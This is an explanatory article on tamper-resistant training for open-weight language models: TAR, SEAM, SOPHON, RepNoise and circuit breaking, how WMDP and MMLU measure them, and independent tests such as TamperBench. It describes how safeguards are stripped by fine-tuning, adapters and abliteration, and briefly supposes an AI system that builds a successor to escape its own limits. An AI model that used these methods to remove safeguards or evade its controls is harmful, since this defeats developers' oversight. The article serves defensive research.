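# Building AI systems whose capabilities are deliberately hard to extend

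## What does it mean for an AI system to be hard to extend?

An AI system is hard to extend when adding an ability that its developer left out or removed takes a lot of resources, even for someone who has a complete copy of the system. Developers build ordinary AI models to be general and easy to adapt, which helps someone who wants assistance with a pathogen as much as it helps a hospital that wants a better reader of X-rays. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make models that stay useful for most purposes but poor at a few, chiefly providing the knowledge behind biological, chemical and computer attacks. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its present form in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to release a model so unhelpful for a chosen harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch".

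### Weights and training

A large language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight, and a large model's many billions of weights determine what it does with an input. The model has no separate store of facts from which an engineer could delete those about smallpox, because the same weights serve many subjects.

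Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model's predictions are wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make the model better at radiology or to teach it to decline certain requests. Anyone with the weights, not just the original developer, can fine-tune the model again for a different purpose.

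They don't even have to adjust all of it. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small correction to some of the tables that hold them. The correction is the product of two thin tables. If the original table is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it has two tables of 4,096 by 8, so there are only 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4 percent as many. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts adapters among the techniques that have made tampering accessible. Tampering here means changing a model's weights or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while running) to defeat a safeguard.

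### Who holds the weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Other models stay on their developer's computers, and customers use them through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then filter inputs and outputs, suspend an account, or withdraw the model. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service and screen the customer's data first, but researchers have crafted harmful training data that passes this screening.

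*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. A developer can ship filters alongside open weights, but users can switch them off, so lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves. This matters for closed models too, because weights can leak. Henderson and colleagues, in the 2023 version of their paper, pointed to Meta's Llama, which Meta gave only to approved applicants but which soon appeared on a file-sharing network.

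### How a finished system gains ability

Some ways of extending a model don't change its weights. A user can write a better prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, or connect the model to documents, a search engine or other software. A user can also give the model more time to reason, so that it writes out intermediate steps before answering. The gains from such methods are significant. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Getting a model to show the most it can do, by these means or by fine-tuning, is called elicitation.

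Other ways of extending a model change its weights. Fine-tuning may use only a handful of examples. Continued pretraining trains the model on large volumes of raw text, such as scientific papers, and can teach it a subject that its earlier training didn't cover. The two methods differ mostly in how much data they use.

A developer can also produce a different model. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Bengio and colleagues cite a DeepSeek model fine-tuned this way at a reported cost of about $10,000, excluding pretraining. The last resort, and the most expensive, is to train a new model from random weights.

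A limit can block one of these routes and leave another open. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dangerous biology from the data they used to train models. The models knew little about the subject but answered questions about it well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. It is unclear how much this matters outside a test. Human experts search the literature better than novices do, and a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be worse at using a search engine to find it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

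### Refused, hidden and absent capabilities

Suppose three models all fail the same question on virology. The first has the answer but refuses to give it because its developer trained it to. The second still has the relevant information in its weights, but later training has disrupted its ability to use that information to answer. Calling this capability hidden doesn't imply that the model intends to hide it. The third never learned the material. Someone who can only type questions may struggle to tell the second and third apart, and a vague refusal from the first can also look like ignorance.

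Refusals are the easiest to remove by tampering. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe them as breaking down after a handful of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. It is harder to tell whether a capability is hidden or gone. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested this after unlearning, which is training that aims to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that tries to pick out the right answer from the model's activations. The probe did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that their method had done more than mask the knowledge. However, they also reported that the method did not prevent relearning in open models. A failed probe is weak evidence that knowledge is gone,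 since the model may still hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

In a more telling check, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned in models whose only protection was circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles the processing of harmful topics. The models can hardly have learned it from unrelated articles, so it must have been in the weights all along. Models that had never been trained on the dangerous text did not improve.

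Models can sometimes piece together general knowledge from scattered hints, so a capability may not be fully absent even when the training data was filtered to exclude it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether a dangerous capability can emerge from training data that would pass every filter.

### Recovery cost and its ceiling

These distinctions matter because they affect the price of getting the capability back. Henderson and colleagues put that price into a formula. Let $C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$ be the computation that an adversary needs to bring weights $\theta$ up to performance $p$ on the blocked task, using the methods $\mathcal{F}$ within reach. Let $\theta^r$ be random weights, the state of a network before any training. The released model then saves the adversary

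$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{compute}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^{r}, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p).$$

The saving is large for an ordinary pretrained model, but a perfect block reduces it to zero. Henderson and colleagues also defined a version for data, which compares the best performance possible from each starting point with a fixed number of training examples. This is the version they measured.

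We can express the compute needed to restore a skill as a share of the compute needed to train it from scratch, instead of subtracting one from the other. If a skill takes a million chip-hours to train from random weights and ten thousand to restore in the released model, the share is 1 percent.

The share has a ceiling of 100 percent, because an adversary can discard the protected weights and train a new model from random ones, and the protection doesn't affect how much computation that takes. Tamirisa and colleagues assume this limit and do not defend against anyone willing to use a significant fraction of the pretraining computation, since such a person could train a model without safeguards. In practice the ceiling is often lower, because the adversary can use an easier substitute. A comparable model without the block may already be available for download, and a small specialised model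 may be enough for a narrow skill.

Tests so far have used far less computation than the original training. The largest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran used 305 million tokens (word fragments) against models trained on 550 billion, or about 0.06 percent, and took some 17 hours on two chips. Their filtered models held up well against it, and the figure is the size of the attack they tried, not a measured cost of recovering the capability. The same share of a $300 million training cost would be about $180,000, which many organisations could afford. For models of the size that researchers usually test, Casper and colleagues write that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker also needs suitable data and some skill, and it is uncertain how much of an obstacle the data presents.

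### Against whom?

The easiest threat to withstand is a careless user. A firm that fine-tunes an open model on its own records may weaken the model's refusals without intending to or noticing. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering, and a limit that fails under it will also fail against deliberate attempts to remove it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts motivated outsiders who have a model's weights into four tiers. Ordinary users run published bypass tools. Skilled developers use adapters on a single machine. Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. Tse and colleagues expect the well-resourced actors to pose most of the danger at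 the frontier, where just running a model takes substantial hardware. But once one team strips a safeguard and uploads the result, everyone else can download it without repeating the work. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards removed already circulate.

Making a model hard to extend doesn't stop a rival developer that can afford its own pretraining. The company can train its own model instead, and loses only the head start it would have gained by extending the existing one.

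The oddest case is an AI system that helps build its successor, because it doesn't need to alter its own weights to get around a limit. It can write the training code and select the data for a new network that never had the limit. Tamper resistance doesn't prevent this, but restricting the system's access to computing power and data might.

### Two scores

Researchers call the subject a model should be bad at the forget domain, and everything it should stay good at the retain domain. They have to measure the model's performance in both because, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would be useless.

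For the forget domain, most of the work uses WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from Li and colleagues. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote it asked about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of hazardous knowledge. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions as commonly used, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, but one version of Li and colleagues' paper gives 1,520. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model lacks knowledge it would need to do harm, but they do not take a high score as proof that it is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

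O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the test, a flaw that affects every result based on the test. They therefore made a stricter set of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a set of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives.

The usual check on the retain domain is MMLU, a test of general knowledge introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The average score can hide damage close to the forget domain. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to a model with 7 billion weights, its WMDP-Bio score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and its MMLU score only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, but its scores on the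 MMLU virology and computer security questions dropped sharply. O'Brien and colleagues report ordinary school and college biology separately for this reason.

### Where the idea came from

Unlearning research predates the worry about weapons and first gained attention as a response to privacy law. Most early methods tried to erase particular records or facts from a model. Henderson and colleagues added an adversary who trains the model again afterwards. Using a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies with neutralised pronouns, they tried to keep the model good at identifying a person's profession while preventing it from learning to identify gender. Even with 50 fine-tuning trials to find the best settings, their simulated adversary identified gender only about as well as it would have starting from random weights. They left testing larger models and measuring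 the compute required to others. Two years later, Tamirisa and colleagues applied the approach to large language models and tested it against as many as 26 different attacks.

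## How can training make weights resist fine-tuning?

The usual way to make open weights resist tampering is to train the finished model a little further before release, so that later fine-tuning on harmful data works slowly or ruins the model.

### Two goals in one loss

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model does on a batch of examples. A language model's loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. An attacker who fine-tunes a model trains it in the same way, but on harmful examples.

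Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write two prominent defences in one form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{def}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{ret}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The defence loss $\mathcal{L}_{def}$ is low when the model resists harmful training, and the retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{ret}$ is low when the model keeps its ordinary ability. $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the defence loss. If a change to the weights lowers the defence loss by 0.3 and raises the retain loss by 0.1, it is worth making when $\lambda$ is 1 but not when $\lambda$ is 5.

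The hard part is choosing the defence loss. Training the model to do badly on harmful examples isn't enough, because an attacker only needs a starting point that improves quickly. Henderson and colleagues showed this in an experiment with professional biographies, using an older method called adversarial censoring. It trains a classifier to predict the forbidden attribute (here, gender) from the model's activations and adjusts the model until the classifier fails. The method made no apparent difference to how well the model identified gender after fine-tuning. They concluded that the defence loss has to measure the model's performance after an attack.

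### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues applied this idea to large language models in a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It has five steps:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering.
2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, usually on text from the forget domain.
3. Measure how well the safeguard has survived, using forget-domain text that the simulated attack did not use.
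4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and change them so that the attacked model would have done better on this measure, while also preserving ordinary ability.
5. Repeat from step 2, 750 times in the main experiments.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{TR}\; \mathbb{E}_{attack \sim \mathcal{A}_{train}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{TR}(attack(\theta);\, \mathcal{D}_{TR})\big] + \lambda_{retain}\, \mathcal{L}_{retain}(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_{retain}).$$

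$\mathcal{A}_{train}$ is the set of attacks that the developer rehearses, and $attack(\theta)$ is the weights that one of these attacks produces from $\theta$. $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, measured on the forget-domain text $\mathcal{D}_{TR}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the rehearsed attacks. $\mathcal{L}_{retain}$ is measured on ordinary text, $\mathcal{D}_{retain}$, and combines the usual prediction loss with a penalty for activations that drift from those of the model before this training. The two $\lambda$ values set how much $\mathcal{L}_{TR}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{retain}$ each count.

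Computing the exact gradient in step 4 would require tracing how a small change in each original weight alters all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this by assuming that the attack adds a fixed amount to each weight. Suppose the attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.62, and the attacked model would be safer if the 0.62 were a little lower. TAR then lowers the original 0.50. The resulting gradient is an approximation, but it makes the method feasible for a model with 8 billion weights.

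The choice of tamper-resistance loss also mattered. Henderson and colleagues had trained for a high prediction loss on the harmful task after the attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low again in the later ones, so an attacker could succeed by continuing to fine-tune. They switched to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over all possible next words. Entropy is highest when every word is equally likely and the model's predictions therefore carry no information. Training for high entropy eventually kept the predictions useless throughout the simulated attack.

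They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They ran 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other two subjects. The attacks ran for 500 steps and differed in data, learning rate, batch size and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each subject's WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25, and on MMLU without the subjects related to the forget domain.

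| Forget domain | WMDP, original model | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attacks (average) | MMLU, original model | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP brought the same model down to 31.2 percent in biology, but the attacks raised its score to 64.9 percent on average. TAR was therefore a large improvement, but the protected models also had a large loss of general knowledge, between 7.5 and 12.6 points. A developer can reduce this loss by accepting less resistance. When Tamirisa and colleagues cut $\lambda_{TR}$ from 4 to 1, the biology model kept 62.5 percent on MMLU, but its average score after attacks rose from 35.2 to 39.9 percent.

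People also need to be able to fine-tune a protected model for harmless purposes. Training the biology-protected model on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 59.7 to 64.7 percent and its WMDP-Bio score by only 2 points. However, when TAR kept the forget-domain score low under attack, the attacked model did badly on everything else too. Tamirisa and colleagues don't count this as a fault, because keeping the stolen model useful is the attacker's problem. But an honest user whose training data happens to include forget-domain text could also end up with a poor model.

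TAR seems much better at withholding a subject than at making refusals last. In the version meant to protect refusals, the loss measured whether the attacked model still preferred refusing over giving a harmful answer. After five attacks with a small set of harmful conversations, the TAR model complied with 63.9 percent of harmful test requests on average, against 72.5 percent for the ordinary Llama model. Before any tampering, it complied with 31.4 percent, against 14.7 percent for the ordinary model. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

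### Starting points that are hard to leave

TAR's basic procedure comes from the self-destructing models of Henderson and colleagues. Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring, also simulates fine-tuning in an inner loop and updates the original weights in an outer one. It aims to find weights from which ordinary tasks are easy to learn, but from which training on the harmful task gets stuck at a poor local optimum. At that point every small change to the weights makes the loss worse, although much better weights exist further away. The name "self-destructing" is a little misleading, because fine-tuning doesn't break anything in the model.

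The model trained against a competent simulated attacker that learned its own output layer and learning rate. On tasks with two possible answers, a model that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the attacker can swap the labels. Letting the simulated attacker make such corrections during training modestly improved the blocking.

The number of simulated fine-tuning steps mattered a lot, and 16 were enough to resist test attacks of up to 1,000 steps. The protected model still learned to identify professions well, and did so better than an ordinary copy of the same network. The comparison favours the protected model, though, because its defence had included training on professions. Henderson and colleagues left open whether such a model can still be adapted to harmless tasks that the defence did not include.

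In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) developed a similar trap for image models and called it non-fine-tunable learning. Their method alternates between two kinds of training. The first simulates up to 50 steps of fine-tuning on the forbidden kind of image, with randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes, and changes the original weights so that the fine-tuned model performs worse. The second trains the model normally on permitted images to repair any damage.

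Deng and colleagues found a mathematical reason why training a classifier to increase the usual loss is unstable. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The usual loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the score for that label has size $1-p$. This is 0.1 when the classifier is doing well, with $p = 0.9$, and 0.99 when it is doing terribly, with $p = 0.01$. The gradient therefore grows as the classifier gets worse, and several runs produced invalid numbers. Deng and colleagues instead minimised $-\log(1-p)$, whose gradient has size $p$, so it shrinks as the classifier gets worse and training stabilises.

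The main test used an image classifier with 54 million weights, trained on ten simple categories of photograph. The goal was to stop anyone from adapting it to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. After 5,000 training steps, the best versions of the unprotected model reached about 85 percent accuracy, and a model trained from random weights reached 62.7 percent. The protected model reached between 10.4 and 15.2 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6 to 96.2 percent.

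These attacks used a simple optimiser called Momentum. Optimisers that adjust the step size separately for each weight did better, and when Deng and colleagues ran them for 50 passes through the data instead of 20, two of them escaped the trap. Accuracy reached 78.8 percent with Adadelta and 75.6 percent with Adam, well above training from scratch. The defence had been trained against simulated attacks that used Adam, but those attacks were short. Escaping took about ten times as many passes as training from scratch needed, so the trap did make the forbidden task require more computation. But the pretrained weights kept some of their value, and by Deng and colleagues' own standard, the attacker had partly succeeded.

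### Making harmful training backfire

In the methods above, an attacker's progress is slow. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to make progress on the harmful task damage the rest of the model. Their method, SEAM, doesn't simulate a sequence of attack steps. It compares two gradients at the current weights: $g_a$, computed on harmful examples, and $g_b$, computed on ordinary ones. Its self-destructive loss is their cosine similarity,

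$$\mathcal{L}_{sd}(\theta) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|},$$

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Training pushes this number down.

A model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows why this works. Suppose the loss on ordinary tasks is $u^2 + v^2$, which is lowest at (0, 0), and the loss on the harmful task is $(u-3)^2 + (v-4)^2$, which is lowest at (3, 4). A developer could release the model at (−0.3, −0.4) or at (0.3, 0.4). Both have an ordinary loss of 0.25, so users would notice no difference. An attacker then takes one step on the harmful task with a learning rate of 0.05.

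| | Released at (−0.3, −0.4) | Released at (0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Harmful gradient | (−6.6, −8.8) | (−5.4, −7.2) |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | −1 |
| Weights after the step | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.57, 0.76) |
| Harmful loss | 30.25 → 24.50 | 20.25 → 16.40 |
| Ordinary loss | 0.25 → 0.0025 | 0.25 → 0.90 |

The attacker improves at the harmful task from either point. From the first, the same step also lowers the ordinary loss, but from the second it more than triples that loss. In general, a harmful step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the ordinary loss by about $-\eta\,(g_a \cdot g_b)$, which is an increase whenever the gradients are opposed. SEAM searches for release points like the second one. But a real model has billions of weights, so an attacker can try many more directions than in this example, and opposed gradients at the released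 weights don't guarantee that every fine-tuning path will damage ordinary ability.

SEAM's full loss has two more parts. One raises the model's loss on harmful examples, so that an attacker needs more fine-tuning and damages the model more in the process. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also turned out to keep its ordinary ability stable. The self-destructive part is hard to compute because it depends on how the gradients change as the weights change. For 7 billion weights, a complete table of those changes would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Wang and colleagues instead estimate what they need from a few extra gradients at slightly shifted weights.

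The main tests of SEAM used Llama-2-7B. The standard attack fine-tuned the model for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples, at each of five learning rates. A classifier scored how harmful the model's answers were, and four standard tests measured its general ability. At the lowest learning rate, the unprotected model had a harmfulness score of 47.3 percent. The SEAM model scored 2.6 percent, still refusing harmful requests and keeping most of its general ability. At the highest learning rate, the unprotected model scored 79.5 percent and the SEAM model scored zero, but the SEAM model's general ability had dropped from 50.8 to 26.6 percent and it was useless, producing strings of disconnected words.

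Before any attack, the training lowered Llama-2-7B's average ability slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8 percent, and that of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 more, from 61.5 to 55.2 percent. The self-destructive loss seems to cause the collapse under attack. When Wang and colleagues reduced that loss's weight to a hundredth of its usual value, an attack that normally made the model collapse left it with a harmfulness score of 67.5 percent and general ability of 47.3 percent.

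Wang and colleagues also tried attacks designed to get around the defence. In one, the attacker added ordinary examples to the harmful training data to keep the model working. At the strongest setting, the model kept a general ability score of 44.6 percent, but its harmfulness reached only 9.4 percent. The paper counts a model as compromised if harmfulness is above 10 percent while ability stays above 30 percent. None of the main attacks on Llama-2-7B met that test, but an attack using categories of harm missing from the defence's training data did, as did some attacks on the newer Llama models. Even so, the highest harmfulness score among these was 17.5 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for the unprotected model under the same attack.

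A collapsed model was very hard to repair. Fifty passes over 10,000 examples raised its general ability by about one point. However, an attacker who has downloaded the weights does not need to repair it, because they can discard the broken copy and restart from the original with gentler settings. The main burden on the attacker is therefore the number of failed attempts before one works.

### Scrambling the representation

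Another group of methods works on a model's activations, which form its internal representations of text. If the representations of harmful text hold no useful information, fine-tuning should have little to build on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, connects this approach to evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin wrapper around a model's existing capabilities. An attacker can remove the wrapper and restore the original behaviour.

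*Representation Noising* (2024), by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, introduced RepNoise, a method whose loss has three parts. One makes the model worse at predicting harmful text, and another preserves its performance on harmless tasks. The third pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise at every layer, so that none keeps a usable representation of that text. Rosati and colleagues presented RepNoise as the first such defence for text generation when the defender has no control over the weights after release. They limited the claim to attacks whose data resembles the data used to build the defence.

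Wang and colleagues suggest why RepNoise falls short. In a model it protects, the gradients from harmful examples point in scattered directions, as expected if the activations are noise, but they are not well separated from the gradients of ordinary examples. Averaged over many harmful batches, they still resemble ordinary gradients, so an attacker with more data or a higher learning rate can make progress.

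Circuit breaking, also known as representation rerouting, instead trains the model so that its activations for harmful inputs are at right angles to those of the original model, as Tamirisa and colleagues describe it. The later layers then receive a pattern unlike the one they learned to use, and the harmful answer becomes incoherent. The method is mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. In their comparison, the Llama model with circuit breaking complied with 1.4 percent of harmful test requests, against 14.7 percent for the ordinary model, and lost only 0.1 points on MT-Bench. But a model that resists prompts very well can still offer almost no protection once somebody changes its weights. After fine-tuning attacks, the model with circuit breaking complied with 84.8 percent of harmful requests, the worst result of the five models compared,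 while the RepNoise model complied with 74.5 percent.

TAR tests scrambling and rehearsal separately. Scrambling, the first step, assigns a fixed random vector to each word fragment of forget-domain text and trains the activations to line up with it. Alone, it hid the knowledge from ordinary users, lowering Llama's WMDP-Bio score to 27.3 percent, but the score averaged 61.6 percent after attacks. Adding rehearsal against simulated attacks made the knowledge harder to recover, reducing that average to 35.2 percent. Rehearsal alone gave almost the same average, 35.5 percent, but left the model scoring 47.3 percent before any attack.

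### Attacks that nobody rehearsed

An attacker can choose the data and its order, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps and which weights to change. A defender can simulate only a few of the possible combinations. For biology, TAR simulated six attacks, all of which changed every weight with the same optimiser for 64 steps. Over 750 rounds, this still took about 48,000 simulated attack steps, nearly a hundred times as many as a single 500-step attack. Simulating 1,000-step attacks for the same number of rounds would take 750,000 steps.

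Defenders therefore train against short simulated attacks and rely on the resistance carrying over to longer, unfamiliar ones, which it does to some extent. Tamirisa and colleagues found that simulating longer attacks gave longer-lasting protection, and that training against 64-step attacks gave consistent resistance for about 500 steps. Beyond that, the result began to depend on the order in which the attack used its data. Protection was also less reliable against attacks using low-rank adapters, which the training had not included.

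Early versions of TAR failed against attacks that switched between ordinary and forget-domain data partway through. When the rehearsals included no such attack, the model's average WMDP-Bio score after two attacks of this kind was 58.7 percent. Adding a 64-step version to the rehearsals lowered that score to 29.7 percent and improved the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that defenders can patch weaknesses as they find them. Defenders can do so before release, but a weakness found later remains in every copy already downloaded.

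Some attacks don't involve training. In many models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, and an attacker can edit the weights to remove it, a technique called abliteration. Wang and colleagues found that abliteration succeeded 98 percent of the time against their own method, SEAM, compared with 99 percent on the unprotected model. SEAM's trap works through gradients, so an attack that takes no gradient steps doesn't set it off. They reduced the success rate to 36 percent by fine-tuning the protected model on 500 more varied refusals, which spread the signal for refusing over more of the answer.

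In 2026, Kuo and colleagues introduced abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which developers can add to TAR or SEAM. ART includes abliteration in the training objective, much as TAR includes fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues report that it lowers the success rates of three attacks by 10 to 20 percent: abliteration, starting the model's answer with a compliant phrase, and the two combined. This gain is modest, and it again covers attacks that the developers had anticipated.

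Other recent work extends the idea of self-destruction. Wang and colleagues describe CTRAP (2025), which rehearses a single step of harmful training and trains the model to collapse into repeating a fixed piece of text after that step. They also describe Token Buncher (2026), which defends against harmful reinforcement learning, where the attacker rewards the model for effective harmful answers instead of supplying examples to copy. The attacks in the main tests of TAR and SEAM all trained the model on examples.

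## Do those defences survive independent tests?

Mostly they don't. Independent testers have usually restored the blocked behaviour with few resources, sometimes by repeating attacks that the inventors of the defences had reported as failures. Some defences still help against a weak or careless attacker.

### Repeating the original attacks

The early claims began to fail in December 2024, when Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The team included Peter Henderson, lead author of the self-destructing models paper, so it was not hostile to the idea. The researchers downloaded the protected models that the defences' developers had released, and mostly used the kinds of attack those developers claimed to resist. For TAR, they tested the version meant to withhold dangerous biological knowledge.

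The original test of RepNoise was deterministic because its code presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they observed, so the original report was accurate. But at two of the three attack strengths, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2 model after the same attack.

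TAR did no better in independent tests, which repeated three of its developers' attacks. The developers had reported that two failed completely and the third partly succeeded, with a WMDP-Bio score of about 45 percent. When the testers ran each attack five times, the best score for each was above 60 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the Llama model before TAR.

A single test is a poor guide because an attacker can try again. If an attack succeeds 40 percent of the time, the defence will probably look sound after one test, but five tests will include at least one successful attack 92 percent of the time.

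Other small changes to the tests also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the inventors' training code with a widely used public library, the attacks succeeded more consistently. Even without tampering, the first released version of TAR went from about 25 percent on WMDP-Bio, the level of guessing, to above 45 percent when they put the questions in Llama's usual conversation format and had people or another model read the answers out of its replies. The original test had therefore overstated how much knowledge the model had lost. A second release fixed this problem, but that model was overly cautious about harmless biology questions.

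Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR sometimes resisted fine-tuning. In those runs, the gradients were very large in the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting changes to the weights broke the model. In runs without the jump, the biology score largely recovered. TAR therefore seems to depend partly on making the start of fine-tuning unstable, which is a much weaker barrier than a lack of knowledge. Both defences also failed after fine-tuning on harmless data, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

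Averaging had hidden some of these weaknesses. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one method using the same data. Only two of the 28 used low-rank adapters, and both largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 25 percent and two brought it to 65 percent, the average would be 27.9 percent. That looks like success, but a real attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked.

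Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method robust under the tests "that we consider". In an early version of the paper, they claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but they reduced this to hundreds of steps in the 2025 conference version.

Qi and colleagues want the inventors of such defences to state their claims the way manufacturers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A defence that only prevents accidental damage to a model's refusals could still be useful if its inventors described it that way.

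### TamperBench

Inventors had also tested their defences against different attacks, with different measures of harm and ability, so nobody could tell which defence was best. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Sixteen were ordinary models, and five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which inventors had already applied their defences, including TAR and circuit breaking. People who had worked on two of these five defences helped write TamperBench, so its results don't come only from rivals.

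The tests cover nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate harmless customisation, and six train the model on harmful examples in different ways. The ninth alters the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. For each pairing of a model and a kind of tampering, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful acceptable result, for a total of 7,560 trials. Attackers can search in the same way, so this is a fairer test than one fixed attack.

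The grading method StrongREJECT measured harmfulness. It uses a second language model to score the tested model's replies to a set of harmful requests. The score runs from 0, for a useless reply, to 1, and depends on whether the tested model complied and how specific and convincing its reply was.

Hossain and colleagues accepted a result only if the model kept most of its general ability, meaning that its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10 percent of its starting value. A model that began at 59 percent could fall to about 53 percent. Without this cap, the search can select broken models. Under one attack, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model complies readily but may be too incompetent to help anyone do harm. The cap also credits self-destructing defences, because an attack that ruins the model doesn't count as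 a success.

MMLU-Pro scores are only a rough proxy for harmful skill, but they track other abilities. When they fell by 10 percent or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming also fell by at least that much in 79 to 89 percent of cases.

All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74 within the cap. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The choice of attack made little difference. The most effective kind averaged 0.84 across the models, while straightforward harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it used adapters. Harmless customisation also made models more harmful, though much less so.

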